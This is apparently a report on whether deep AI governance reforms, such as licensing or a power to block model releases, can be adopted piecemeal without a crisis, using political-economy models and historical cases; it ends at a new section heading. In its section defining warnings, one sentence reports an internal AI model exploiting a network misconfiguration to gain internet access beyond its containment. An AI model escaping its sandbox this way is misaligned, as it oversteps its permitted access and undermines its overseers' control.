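# Can large institutional reforms for advanced AI be adopted piecemeal, without a crisis?

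## What counts as a deep reform, a piecemeal reform and a crisis

A government could set up a regulator with the legal power to block the release of AI models it judges too dangerous. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether any government will do this before an AI system has caused a disaster. They have the same disagreement about other large changes, such as compulsory licences for AI developers. Economists and political scientists have argued for decades about the more general question of whether governments make big changes only after something has gone badly wrong.

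In this report, advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which the industry calls frontier models. The newest can write software, do research and carry out long tasks with little supervision. People want new institutions because these systems could do great harm as well as great good. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model, and argues that the size of these risks depends on how companies build the systems and how societies govern them.

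Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that new rules would bind, and wants governments to have the power to block dangerous systems (Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous' AI systems*). ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes independent national regulators that would license frontier developers and oversee their models before, during and after development. Some rules already exist, including a US order on screening models before release (Bhutia, *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending*).

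Some people in the industry think stronger regulation will require a disaster. In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell recalls the head of an AI company, whom he did not name, saying in private that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case because governments would then regulate. The remark is evidence that some people who run these companies hold this belief, but not that it is true.

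### Deep reform and piecemeal reform

A deep reform changes who holds authority, what they may compel, or what the state owes its citizens. Its opposite is a change of settings within existing rules. For example, if the landlord of a block of flats raises the monthly service charge from 40 to 45 pounds, only a setting has changed. But if the landlord signs an agreement that lets the tenants' committee veto any large item of spending, the reform is deep because the tenants gain authority, even if the charge stays the same.

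In *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, a study of British economic policy between 1970 and 1989, Hall (1993) separates the goals of a policy, the instruments that serve those goals, and the settings of the instruments. For old-age pensions, the goal is to ease the financial problems of the elderly, the pension is the instrument, and the benefit level is the setting. A first-order change alters only the settings, as most annual British budgets did. A second-order change introduces new instruments for the same goals, such as Britain's 1976 cash limits on public spending. A third-order change alters the goals as well as the instruments and settings. Hall's example is Britain's turn from Keynesian policy, in which the state manages total spending, to monetarist policy, which gives priority to controlling the money supply and inflation.

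Deep reform overlaps with Hall's third-order change, but the two are not the same. A country's first state pension is a deep reform because it gives citizens a new entitlement, though under Hall's scheme it might be only a new instrument for an old goal. A government can also change its goals without giving anyone a new power. Powers and entitlements are a better test for comparing cases across countries and centuries because readers can check them in the text of a law, whereas the goals behind a policy are often open to interpretation.

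The depth of a reform is a matter of degree. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) describes a range of current proposals, including requirements that AI companies report serious incidents involving their internal models, give independent evaluators real access, carry insurance, and assess a model before using it to build its successor. A power to forbid a release lets a government compel far more than a duty to report incidents does. Moving the deadline for a report from fifteen days to ten would only change a setting within an existing rule.

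A piecemeal reform is one that lawmakers adopt in separate steps, each of which can pass and operate alone. A town that builds cycle lanes one street at a time is reforming piecemeal, because each lane is useful even if the council never builds the next. Incident reporting for AI could be adopted this way, since it works without a licensing system. A power to block releases would be harder to adopt alone, because it needs a standard of safety, people able to test models against that standard, and someone with the authority to decide. Lorica, who is wary of new regulation in general, asks who would set the criteria and doubts that government agencies can hire enough people who understand the systems. Lawmakers might get around these problems by introducing testing before the power to block.

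A reform can be both deep and piecemeal, because depth describes the content of a change and "piecemeal" describes the route to it. Hall doubted that this happens often, arguing that first- and second-order changes do not automatically lead to third-order ones and that ordinary policymaking can go on for a long time without upsetting the ideas on which it rests. This argument came from an analogy with Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which routine research goes on within a framework until a revolution replaces it. Small changes could still sometimes lead to large ones, since Hall claimed only that they do not do so automatically. A piecemeal reform can also involve crises, for example if it is adopted in five steps and a disaster precedes each one.

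### Crisis, threatened crisis and warning

A crisis is an event that caused large, visible harm in the five years before a reform and that the adopters gave as a reason for the reform. In the block of flats, a fire that injures several tenants is a crisis if the landlord fits sprinklers the next spring and names the fire as the reason. Without the requirement that adopters cite the event, almost every reform in history would count as following a crisis, because something bad happens in any five-year period.

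In a threatened crisis, no large harm has happened yet, but those adopting the reform act because they fear revolt, war or collapse. For example, a landlord might install sprinklers, though there has been no fire, because the tenants have voted to stop paying rent until the work begins.

A warning is an alarming event or finding that causes little harm itself but points to greater harm. The essay *Warning Shots* gives an everyday example. Its writer ignored a habit they knew was unhealthy until a routine blood test at work showed a high level of triglycerides, a type of fat. The writer had come to no harm but changed the habit almost at once. Lorica recounts a similar AI case from September 2026, when an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet. The company paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards.

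These distinctions differ from those in the literature. The standard term in the study of disaster policy is "focusing event". *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives the definition that the political scientist Thomas Birkland, one of its co-authors, proposed in 1997: an event that is sudden, fairly rare, harmful or revealing of possible future harm, concentrated on a definable place or community, and known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. This definition covers both crises and warnings, which this report separates because the dispute is about whether people have to be hurt first. DeLeo and colleagues also conclude that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in the classic sense, since it came on slowly, experts had expected it, and it struck no single place. This report does not require a crisis to be sudden, so it counts a reform as following a crisis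 if its adopters cited the pandemic within five years. Slow harms are still a problem, because a decline that takes twenty years is difficult to date.

Writers on AI use "warning shot" more broadly than this report uses "warning". The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, applies the phrase to any event that makes extreme future risks vivid to policymakers and the public, including the Chernobyl accident, the discovery of the ozone hole and arguably the release of ChatGPT. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a post arguing for a halt to frontier AI development, includes even a pandemic that someone created with an AI's help, because it would fall short of human extinction. Under this report's definitions, such a pandemic would be a crisis, as Chernobyl was, while the discovery of the ozone hole was a warning.

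Harm also has to be visible, and the most technically serious incident is not always the most visible. The same post contrasts two cyberattacks. In 2015 attackers cut the power of about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security community took much notice. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, did no physical damage, but it led to fuel shortages, panic buying and White House involvement.

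### Necessary, sufficient or more likely

People who say that reform "takes a crisis" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

The strongest claim is that deep reform requires a crisis. *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023) reproduces a 1982 passage in which the economist wrote that "Only a crisis — actual or perceived — produces real change." One clear case of deep reform in calm times would refute this as a general law, though someone could still hold that it is true of AI. The words "actual or perceived" make the claim much harder to refute, because a determined reader can find a perceived crisis before almost anything. Treating threatened crises and warnings as their own categories distinguishes the claim that large harm must come first, which historical cases could refute, from the looser claim that somebody must be frightened.

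The claim that a crisis is *sufficient* for deep reform, so that reform follows once a crisis comes, is a separate one, and it is false as a general rule. The executive in Russell's story seems to have assumed something like it. The Option Space points out that the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding international action plan, while Chernobyl led to two binding conventions. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings in the United States capture political attention but do not often change policy. For AI, If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* describes how a disaster might have the opposite effect. After an AI-assisted biological attack, companies could argue that they must hurry to build a better AI for defence.

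The most modest claim is that a crisis makes deep reform *more likely*. Testing it requires comparing rates of reform with and without a crisis. Easterly and Drazen (2001) attempted this in *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, and their results varied with how they measured a crisis.

Let R be a deep reform and C a recent crisis. The necessary claim is P(R | no C) = 0, the sufficient claim is P(R | C) = 1, and the modest claim is P(R | C) > P(R | no C). If deep reforms happen at all, the necessary claim implies the modest one, but the modest one does not imply it. Suppose a country has ten years that closely follow a crisis and ninety calm ones, and passes deep reforms in three of the ten and nine of the ninety. A deep reform is then three times as likely in a year that follows a crisis, at 30 per cent against 10, yet three quarters of the country's deep reforms came in calm years. Someone who remembered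 only the reforms that followed crises would wrongly conclude that reform needs a crisis.

### The coding rule

Béland and Powell, writing on continuity and change in social policy, discuss the point that an analyst needs a stated time frame and stated categories to tell significant changes from insignificant ones. This report therefore gives each historical reform the first of these four marks that fits. The mark is "crisis" if a large, visible harm occurred in the five years before adoption and the adopters cited it, "threatened crisis" if the adopters acted from fear of revolt, war or collapse, "warning" if an alarming event or finding prompted them, and "none" otherwise.

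The markings are this report's own judgement, and doubtful cases are labelled "borderline". Some examples from outside the main historical cases, most of which The Option Space recounts, show how the rule works.

| Reform | What came before it | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions on nuclear accident notification and assistance, 1986 | Chernobyl, five months earlier: fallout across Europe, about 116,000 people evacuated at first | Crisis |
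| US Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, which ended a long deadlock in Congress | Crisis |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | No disaster in space, but fear of a nuclear arms race in orbit | Threatened crisis (borderline: none) |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, 1987 | Discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | Warning |
| Reforms at the US nuclear regulator after 1979 | Three Mile Island: a partial meltdown with negligible release and no immediate deaths, but about 140,000 people left their homes | Warning (borderline: crisis) |

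The five-year limit is a compromise. Public attention fades much faster than that, but legislatures are slow, and a two-year limit would miss laws that a disaster plainly caused. A longer limit would put more reforms under "crisis". Relying on stated reasons also does this, because politicians often cite a recent disaster to win support for a plan they had ready long before. The rule's errors will therefore probably make crises look more important than they were, so a reform marked "none" is stronger evidence.

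The table for each field also gives the number of years from the first serious proposal to adoption. A serious proposal is a bill, an official report or a worked-out plan that lawmakers could have adopted at the time, so a scientist's first worry does not count. The delay matters for AI because a deep reform that passed after sixty years without a crisis would show that a crisis is not necessary, but would not reassure anyone who expects dangerous systems within ten years. The last column records any later repeal, or any new law that took away the reform's main power or entitlement, because a reform passed in a panic may not last after the panic ends.

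A list of reforms leaves out crises that led to no reform and calm decades in which nothing changed. It can count against the claim that reform requires a crisis, but it cannot show how much a crisis raises the odds of reform. Estimating that requires studies that include years without reform.

People take three positions on whether large AI reforms can be adopted without a crisis. The first is that deep reform needs a crisis, because only a large harm can overcome habit and the resistance of those who profit from the present rules. The second is that small steps, each modest enough to pass in ordinary times, can add up to deep reform. The third is that governments should build institutions early, while the stakes look low, and use them when a crisis comes.

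## The case that deep reform needs a crisis

The view that deep reform needs a crisis became conventional wisdom among economists in the 1980s and 1990s. Much of Latin America, Africa and Asia fell into debt crises in those years, and many governments there then balanced their budgets, opened their markets to imports and sold state companies. Tommasi (2002), in *Crisis, Political Institutions, and Policy Reform*, quotes Robert Bates and Anne Krueger, who wrote in 1993 that no reform programme on record had begun while growth was satisfactory and prices were stable. Economists said similar things about richer countries. Max Corden thought Australia had reformed less than New Zealand because things never got as bad in Australia, according to Rodrik's 1996 survey, *Understanding Economic Policy Reform*.

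A reform that would leave most people better off ought to pass even in calm times, so anyone who thinks it needs a crisis has to explain what blocks it the rest of the time.

### Crises change beliefs

The economist Arnold Harberger, whom Tommasi quotes, described how experienced officials hold a view of the economy that already explains most bad news, so even hyperinflations and deep recessions can leave it unchanged. Occasionally something happens that the view cannot explain, and they revise it. Tommasi extends the idea to politicians, journalists and the public, who tend to believe less in economic reform than economists do. An inflation that wipes out savings reaches everyone at once, not just the few people an expert report would persuade. Applied to AI, the argument is that specialists' tests of dangerous models will persuade few voters until those voters see the danger for themselves.

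People may also accept more risk in a crisis. The political scientist Kurt Weyland used prospect theory to explain presidents' bold reforms. The theory holds that people take more risks when they face losses than when they face gains. A president with a growing economy has a lot to lose from an untested reform, but one whose economy is collapsing may feel there is little left to protect.

What people learn from a crisis depends on who explains it. Rodrik argues that the debt crisis of 1982 struck countries that had failed to adjust their budgets and monetary policy, and that trade protection had little to do with it. India, one of the most protected economies in the world, escaped the crisis because it had been careful with public money. But many economists, including those at the World Bank, blamed both protection and overspending, so governments reformed both. Countries can also fail to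 learn a lasting lesson. Rodrik notes that Turkey went through four boom-and-bust cycles after the 1950s, about one per decade.

### Crises weaken the groups that profit from the status quo

*The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), by the economist Mancur Olson, gives the best-known account of vested interests. A limit on steel imports is worth a lot to each steel company and costs each car buyer only a little, so the companies organise and the buyers don't. In Econlib's summary of the argument, other industries see the steel producers succeed and form their own lobbies, which multiply as a country ages and slow its growth. Olson inferred that if a dictatorship or an occupying army had destroyed a country's lobbies, the country should grow quickly once it had a stable legal order, citing West Germany and Japan after the Second World War.

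This is weak evidence about reform. Olson was explaining growth rates, and both countries had other reasons to grow fast, including how much the war had destroyed. Total defeat and occupation also go far beyond what most people mean by a crisis.

A milder version of the argument does not require military occupation. Industries that want protection usually present it as good for the whole country. Tommasi writes that when the country is doing badly and the public connects the failure to those policies, their defenders lose ground in public debate and politicians gain less by supporting them. Legislatures also decide differently in a crisis. In normal times many players can propose amendments, which suits all of them as long as delay does little harm. Once delay becomes very harmful, they may prefer to let the government make one proposal and then vote yes or no, so lobbies that rely on amendments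 lose their chance to change the bill.

Rodrik shows how a government can use that moment. He defines a political cost-benefit ratio as the income a reform moves between groups for each unit of extra income it creates. For a tariff cut the ratio is roughly 1/(μεt), where t is the tariff, μ is the share of imports in domestic consumption and ε measures how strongly import demand responds to price. If t is 50 per cent, μ is 0.2 and ε is 2, the ratio is 5. Five pesos change hands for every peso the country gains, so the cut provokes a lot of opposition for a small benefit. But suppose a government facing hyperinflation offers a single package that ends the inflation and cuts the tariff. If ending the inflation raises everyone's income by 10 per cent, the ratio for the package falls well below 1. Protected industries would prefer to end the inflation without cutting the tariff, but the government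 doesn't offer them that choice.

In *When Ideas Trump Interests*, however, Rodrik accepts that any serious account of politics must include organised interests but denies that they ultimately determine outcomes, because ideas shape what groups want and which policies they think possible. If he is right, a well-designed proposal could sometimes get round a lobby without a disaster to weaken it.

Tommasi questions how deep the resulting changes go. He distinguishes between ordinary policies such as tax rates, rules about who may set those policies, and the constitutional and electoral rules that govern how a country makes the other two. The crises of the 1980s and 1990s helped governments change tax systems and make central banks independent. Central bank independence counts as a deep reform because it moves authority. But constitutional and electoral rules mostly stayed the same, and Tommasi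 thinks this is why governments often carried out their reforms badly. His main case is Argentina, which Washington treated as a model through the 1990s and which was in crisis again when he wrote. In slides from 2025, he still says that crises create opportunities for change, and adds that they raise political risk.

### Crises end wars of attrition

Sometimes every powerful group agrees that a policy must change, but nothing happens because they disagree about who will pay. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) explains long delays in closing budget deficits this way. The paper borrows the war of attrition from biology, in which two animals fight over a prize until one drops out.

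Suppose two floors of a block of flats share a leaking roof that costs 1,000 pounds to repair. The floor that gives in first pays 700 pounds and the other pays 300, so outlasting the other floor saves 400 pounds. Neither floor knows how much damage the other is suffering. If the leak costs one floor 20 pounds a week, that floor does better to wait another week as long as it thinks the other has more than a 5 per cent chance of giving in that week, because 5 per cent of 400 is 20. If a storm raises the damage to 100 pounds a week, waiting makes sense only when that chance is above 25 per cent. Waiting now costs more, so one floor gives in sooner, even though the residents have learned nothing new about the roof.

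In general, a group keeps waiting while p × G > c, where p is the chance that its rival gives in during the next period, G is the gain from outlasting the rival and c is the harm the group suffers by waiting that long. Alesina and Drazen prove that if instability does more harm, the expected settlement comes sooner. They also prove that the groups settle at once if they would share the burden equally, because G is then zero, and that more unequal shares lead to longer delays. Delay also requires uncertainty, because if everyone knew which group was suffering more, that group would have no reason to hold out.

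Their main historical case is France after the First World War. Almost everyone accepted that the state had to close its deficit. In 1922 a centrist finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20 per cent across the board. Conservatives opposed the plan because they wanted higher taxes on goods, which fell mostly on the poor, and Socialists opposed it because they wanted a levy on capital. Eighteen months of inaction followed, with rising inflation, capital flight and speculation against the franc. Parliament passed a conservative tax bill in 1924, but that settlement collapsed after the left won the next election. In 1926 Raymond Poincaré finally stabilised the currency with a programme much like his own from 1924. It raised indirect taxes and cut tax rates for the richest, so most of the cost fell on voters of the left, which had been losing the political contest.

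The model supports the claim that crises are *necessary* less than people often assume. In most versions of the game, somebody eventually gives in without an outside shock, because each side gradually learns that its rival is not the kind to give in early. Alesina and Drazen reject the idea that countries wait until things get really bad, since anyone can see the deterioration coming. They also point out that many stabilisations don't coincide with a visible change in outside conditions. In their model, a crisis brings a settlement sooner. A later test, *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006), found that stabilisations were more likely in times of crisis and under strong governments.

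One exception supports the stronger claim. A group never gives in if it would be worse off losing than living with the problem. Alesina and Drazen think this may describe France in the 1930s, when the country again ran large deficits but had no high inflation to make the stalemate painful. The stalemate lasted until the Second World War.

Drazen and Grilli (1990), in *The Benefit of Crises for Economic Reforms*, conclude that very high inflation can leave a country better off by ending a social conflict. In their model, measures that make inflation easier to live with delay reform. One example is indexation, which raises wages and other payments automatically with prices. Alesina and Drazen say the same logic applies to any worthwhile policy change whose costs fall unevenly. Compulsory safety testing for AI would fit if companies and governments all accepted the need for it but each held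 out for someone else to pay.

### A reform that most would welcome can lose the vote

A good reform can fail even if no lobby has special influence and nobody is waiting for a rival to give in. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) show this with a simple vote in *Resistance to Reform*. Of 100 voters, 40 know that they will gain 0.2 each from the reform. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 0.2 each and 40 will lose 0.2 each, but none of them knows which group they are in. Everyone knows the totals.

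If the reform passes, 60 people gain and 40 lose, and the country as a whole gains 60 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2 = 4. But each of the 60 uncertain voters works out the average result for someone in their position:

(20 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2) / 60 = −4/60 ≈ −0.067

All 60 therefore vote no, and the reform fails by 60 votes to 40. These voters are rational and care only about their average result, so fear of risk is not why they vote no.

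A crisis can reverse the vote. If it makes everybody worse off by an amount d under the old policy, and the reform would spare them this loss, each uncertain voter compares an expected loss of 0.067 from the reform with a certain loss of d from doing nothing.

| Loss to everyone if nothing changes (d) | What an uncertain voter expects to gain from the reform, compared with doing nothing | Result |
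|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.067 | Fails, 40 to 60 |
| 0.05 | −0.017 | Fails, 40 to 60 |
| 0.10 | +0.033 | Passes, 100 to 0 |

A fall of 0.05 hurts all 100 people but changes no votes. If the fall exceeds 0.067, the reform passes unanimously. The reform can also outlast the crisis, because 60 people then know they have gained and will vote to keep it.

The result depends on the reform fixing the problem. If everyone will be worse off by d whether or not the reform passes, d cancels out of the comparison and the vote stays at 60 to 40. So an AI disaster would win votes for licensing only if people believed licensing would help prevent the next one.

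Compensation can also win the vote without a crisis. Suppose each of the 60 eventual winners pays 0.12 into a fund for the 40 losers, who then receive 0.18 each. A winner ends up with 0.08 and a loser with −0.02. The average for an uncertain voter becomes slightly positive, at about 0.013, so all 100 vote yes. But after the reform the 60 winners have a majority and can vote to stop paying, a problem that Fernandez and Rodrik raise themselves. Voters who foresee this will vote no, so compensation works only if something makes the promise to pay hard to break.

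Uncertainty can also help a bad reform pass. In a second example from the same article, 10 voters in 100 are sure to gain 0.3, and of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067. The 90 don't know who will lose, so each expects to gain about 0.015 and the reform passes. The 70 losers then learn that they have lost and can repeal it. The bias towards the status quo arises because voters who pass a reform find out how it affects them and can correct a mistake, while voters who reject it find out nothing and will reject it again. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on the model, points out that repeal becomes less likely as people move into the activities that benefit from a reform. They then vote to keep it, even if they would have opposed it with full knowledge at the start.

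Fernandez and Rodrik wanted to explain why business in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey opposed opening the economy to trade, then became the policy's firmest defender after authoritarian governments imposed it. They write that large trade reforms have nearly always come with either an economic crisis or a change of political regime, so by their account a crisis is only one way to overcome the bias against reform. They expect the same bias whenever people can't identify a reform's winners beforehand. Many AI rules fit that description. A small software company, for example, can't easily tell whether licensing frontier developers would protect it from unsafe products or only make the tools it buys more expensive.

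### The argument applied to AI

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case of this kind about AI in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House. They think rapid progress towards global rules may become possible only when the consequences of inaction become too serious for governments and companies to ignore.

Their diagnosis starts with the United States and China. The US hosts many of the largest AI companies and sees no reason to bind them through a treaty. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Each hopes that advanced AI will bring a strategic advantage its rival can't match. Smaller powers worry about losing access to the technology, so they are less keen on strict rules. International bodies have little power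 to enforce anything, and the United Nations works by consensus, which tends to limit agreements to what the most reluctant member will accept.

Private companies make most of the important decisions about AI, and they have far more money than the officials who might supervise them. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate of 527 billion dollars for the capital spending of the largest cloud companies in 2026. The EU set aside 1 billion euros to implement and enforce its AI Act, and Britain gave its AI Safety Institute 100 million pounds over two years. Governments also disagree about the basic facts. Companies run most of the tests on their own models and have commercial reasons to keep the results private, so governments have little shared evidence to negotiate from.

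On this account, a crisis would help by shortening the time for decisions and weakening the players who can veto them. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the nuclear safety conventions after Chernobyl and the banking rules after 2008. They don't treat a crisis as sufficient, and much of their paper recommends ways for governments and companies to prepare for one. The situation partly resembles the war of attrition, since nobody wants to move first. But when neighbours on two floors share a leaking roof, only one of them has to give in. If one state accepts limits on its AI companies and the other doesn't, the danger from the other state's companies remains. A treaty needs both states to change course together, so a crisis would have to make cooperation more attractive than racing to both at once.

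All of this concerns international rules, and much of it applies less strongly to domestic ones. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves say that the US can regulate its own industry if it chooses. Congress can legislate without China's agreement, and the US order on screening models before release did not need it either. National governments can enforce rules through courts and fines, which international bodies mostly cannot do. A parliament can also pass a law by majority while its members still disagree about the facts.

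Other obstacles remain at national level. The companies can lobby one government as easily as several, and Wilkinson and colleagues report that the digital industry's lobbying budget in Brussels rose by more than half in four years. Rivalry with other countries is also an argument in domestic politics. France and Germany successfully pressed for weaker rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act because they feared for their own companies' competitiveness, but the EU still passed the Act. Regulators also lack staff and computing power, though a legislature can fix that with an ordinary budget vote. The Chatham House argument is therefore fairly strong for a treaty limiting frontier development and much weaker for a national law that licenses developers.

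### Is the claim a tautology?

Rodrik finds a "strong element of tautology" in the thesis. Governments think about changing a policy when it seems to be failing, and a crisis is just an extreme case of that failure. He writes that reform following a crisis is no more surprising than smoke following fire.

He also complains that almost nothing could refute the thesis. When a country in crisis fails to reform, supporters of the thesis can say the crisis was not yet severe enough. Luiz Carlos Bresser Pereira, who was briefly Brazil's finance minister in 1987, gave this explanation for why the president had not backed his budget plan. People also apply the idea loosely. Corden, for instance, cited Australia as a case of a mild crisis and modest reform, while John Williamson and Stephan Haggard listed it, along with Colombia and Portugal, among the countries that reformed without a crisis.

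Rodrik thinks the more useful question is why South Korea's politicians changed course at the first hint of trouble, while Brazil came close to hyperinflation several times before its politicians acted. He thinks the war-of-attrition model may explain the difference. Where people share income and wealth fairly evenly and trust the government to treat them fairly, each group has less reason to fear that it will bear the whole burden, and so has little to gain by waiting. If he is right, uneven burdens explain much of the delay, and countries that share the burden fairly may need only a small shock before they reform.

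Easterly and Drazen answer the objection by making the thesis more precise. It is a truism that governments act when things are bad, but not that they act only when things are *very* bad, because a country with 40 per cent inflation already has every reason to change its policies. The more precise thesis predicts that countries do better after extreme episodes than after moderate ones, which could turn out to be false. Their data supported this prediction for inflation but not for budget deficits.

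The models above give reasons to expect such a threshold. In the vote among 100 people, a loss of 0.05 changed nothing, while a loss of 0.10 led to a unanimous vote for the reform. In France, the deficits of the 1930s hurt people too little to end the stalemate.

A researcher studying inflation can decide what counts as very bad before looking at what happened next, but there is no agreed scale for harm from AI. Unless people who think deep reform needs a crisis say in advance how large a crisis they mean, they can dismiss every incident that leads to no new law as too small. The unnamed executive who spoke to Stuart Russell of a Chernobyl-scale disaster did name a size. If the executive meant that nothing smaller would bring reform, a government that gained the power to block dangerous models without a disaster on that scale would disprove the claim.

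## The case that small steps can produce deep reform

Some large changes happen in stages. Britain's House of Lords, for instance, lost much of its power and then most of its hereditary members through separate reforms between 1911 and 2000. People who think deep reform can happen this way more generally have to explain how a modest step passes in ordinary times, and how a series of such steps can change who holds authority.

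### Learning by trial and error

The philosopher Karl Popper defended small steps in his 1945 book *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. He recommended "piecemeal social engineering" over "utopian engineering", the attempt to remodel a whole society from a blueprint. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper's reformer changes one institution at a time to deal with a concrete problem such as unemployment, watches what happens and adjusts. If a government changes ten institutions at once and unemployment falls, nobody can tell which change caused the fall. Popper also thought that utopian planners would need to concentrate power, and that their hostility to criticism would keep them from learning of their own mistakes.

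The steps Popper called piecemeal can be fairly large. He included the creation of new institutions, so a country's first unemployment insurance scheme would fit his method even though it gives citizens a new entitlement. While writing the book, he even regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, though he later became a firm opponent of Soviet communism.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom reached a similar conclusion in *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959) by asking how officials make decisions. He imagines an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. The textbook method would be to rank every relevant value, from full employment to protecting small savings, list every possible policy, including abolishing all markets, and work out which serves those values best. Nobody has the time or information to do this. In practice the administrator picks one main goal,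 such as stable prices, compares a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, and expects to return to the subject later.

Lindblom's method also makes agreement easier. The University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?* describes the textbook method, in which officials clarify their values before they compare policies. In Lindblom's method they do both at once, so two people can agree on a policy without agreeing on why it is good. A legislator who worries about fraud and another who worries about human extinction could both vote for a duty to report AI incidents.

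Lindblom thought that officials know the history of past steps in a way outsiders do not. Travelwest's *No. 94 Incrementalism (or muddling through)*, a briefing on his work, adds that officials and outsiders may both talk intelligently and still find each other unsatisfactory. Officials may react this way to experts who hand them a complete plan for AI. In a second article, published in 1979, Lindblom argued that a quick series of small changes can transform a policy sooner than an occasional large one, because small changes provoke less opposition.

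Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, judges that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning has held up well. That criticism explains why governments usually take small steps and why that is prudent. It does not show that small steps add up to deep reform, because a government could take them for fifty years without changing who holds power.

### Four kinds of gradual change

In 2005, Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen catalogued the ways institutions change gradually. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010) takes four kinds of change from that catalogue and tries to predict which will occur. It starts from the idea that institutions distribute money and power unequally, so the losers keep looking for ways to change them. Rules also never cover every situation, so people can fight over how to apply them even when nobody can change the text.

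Their prediction depends on how strong the veto players are and how much discretion people have in applying the rules. A veto player is a person or group able to block a change, such as a second chamber of parliament or a lobby that can reliably stop a bill.

| Kind of change | What happens | Veto players | Discretion | An example from Mahoney and Thelen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layering | Reformers add new rules beside the old ones | Strong | Little | Conservatives in Europe could not dismantle public pensions but added voluntary private ones |
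| Drift | The rules stay the same while the world changes | Strong | Much | Japan's ruling party did not move parliamentary seats to the cities as voters moved there |
| Conversion | People use the old rules for a new purpose | Weak | Much | The YMCA turned from a religious mission into a general community organisation |
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones, suddenly or slowly | Weak | Little | Markets in China compete with state control and may slowly overtake it |

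Strong veto players can usually protect an old rule from repeal, and often from reinterpretation (conversion). They find it harder to stop someone from adding a new rule beside it. They also find it hard to stop drift, because keeping a rule effective in a changing world takes active work. Discretion matters too, since conversion requires ambiguous wording and drift happens more easily when officials can neglect a rule without breaking it. Under the same American workplace safety law, for example, results have varied greatly with how vigorously each president's officials enforced it.

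The clearest case of a small step that became a deep reform is the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress created in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The provision nearly failed, and Congress passed it only after making the commission very weak. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges read the law broadly. This produced one of the strongest affirmative action systems in the world, which changed what the state could compel employers to do.

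However, the commission fits the prediction badly. American politics has many veto players and the law left much to interpretation, so the theory predicts drift rather than conversion. The theory can account for the conversion if opponents had strong vetoes over new statutes but weak ones over court judgments. Mahoney and Thelen allow a group's veto power to vary between institutions, but someone who decides afterwards which vetoes mattered can make almost any case fit their table.

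Applied to AI, the theory implies that in a country where companies can block bills at many points, reformers will do better adding duties alongside existing law than replacing it. It also implies that AI rules can drift, weakening with no change to their text. Suppose a law covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less, dangerous models will fall outside the law without its opponents having to act. A fixed number leaves officials no discretion, so Mahoney and Thelen's table implies that this rule should be fairly safe from drift. Their example of the Japanese seats suggests otherwise, since the fixed allocation of seats was also a precise rule and it still drifted.

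### Why a trial can pass when the full reform cannot

Mahoney and Thelen explain what form a gradual change will take, but not why a legislature would vote for the first step. *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) compares sudden and gradual reform in a model of Eastern Europe's move to a market economy. People in the model do not know whether the reforms will work for the country or for them personally. Dewatripont and Roland conclude that gradual packages may be easier to start.

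A much simpler example shows why. Suppose a reform will bring a gain of 10 with probability 0.4 and a loss of 10 with probability 0.6. Its expected value is

0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2

so voters reject it. Now suppose the government offers a trial. If the reform proves bad, voters lose 1 and stop it. If it proves good, they keep it and gain the full 10. The trial is worth

0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = +3.4

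so voters accept it, although the reform is no more likely to succeed than before. They would accept a trial at any cost of failure below about 6.7.

The trial is valuable only because voters can stop it. Let q be the chance that they cannot stop a bad reform once it has begun, perhaps because a new agency fights for its own survival. The average loss from a bad reform is then 1 + 9q, and the trial's expected value is 3.4 − 5.4q, which is negative when q exceeds about 63 per cent. A government that wants a first step to pass should therefore make it easy to repeal, for example by including an expiry date.

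Dewatripont and Roland also conclude that reformers should order the steps so that each one creates supporters for the next. A law that required independent tests of frontier models would create testing firms with a reason to campaign for wider testing. Developers who had already paid for the tests would have a reason to want their rivals to pay too. In Fernandez and Rodrik's example, a majority voted against a good reform because they did not know who would gain from it. Trying a small step first partly solves this problem because more voters know who gains after a trial.

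The model gives a reason to expect reversible steps to pass in calm times, but it is not evidence that they have. Eastern Europe's market reforms began after communist governments had collapsed, and gradualism was by then a way of carrying out reform.

### Officials are at risk too

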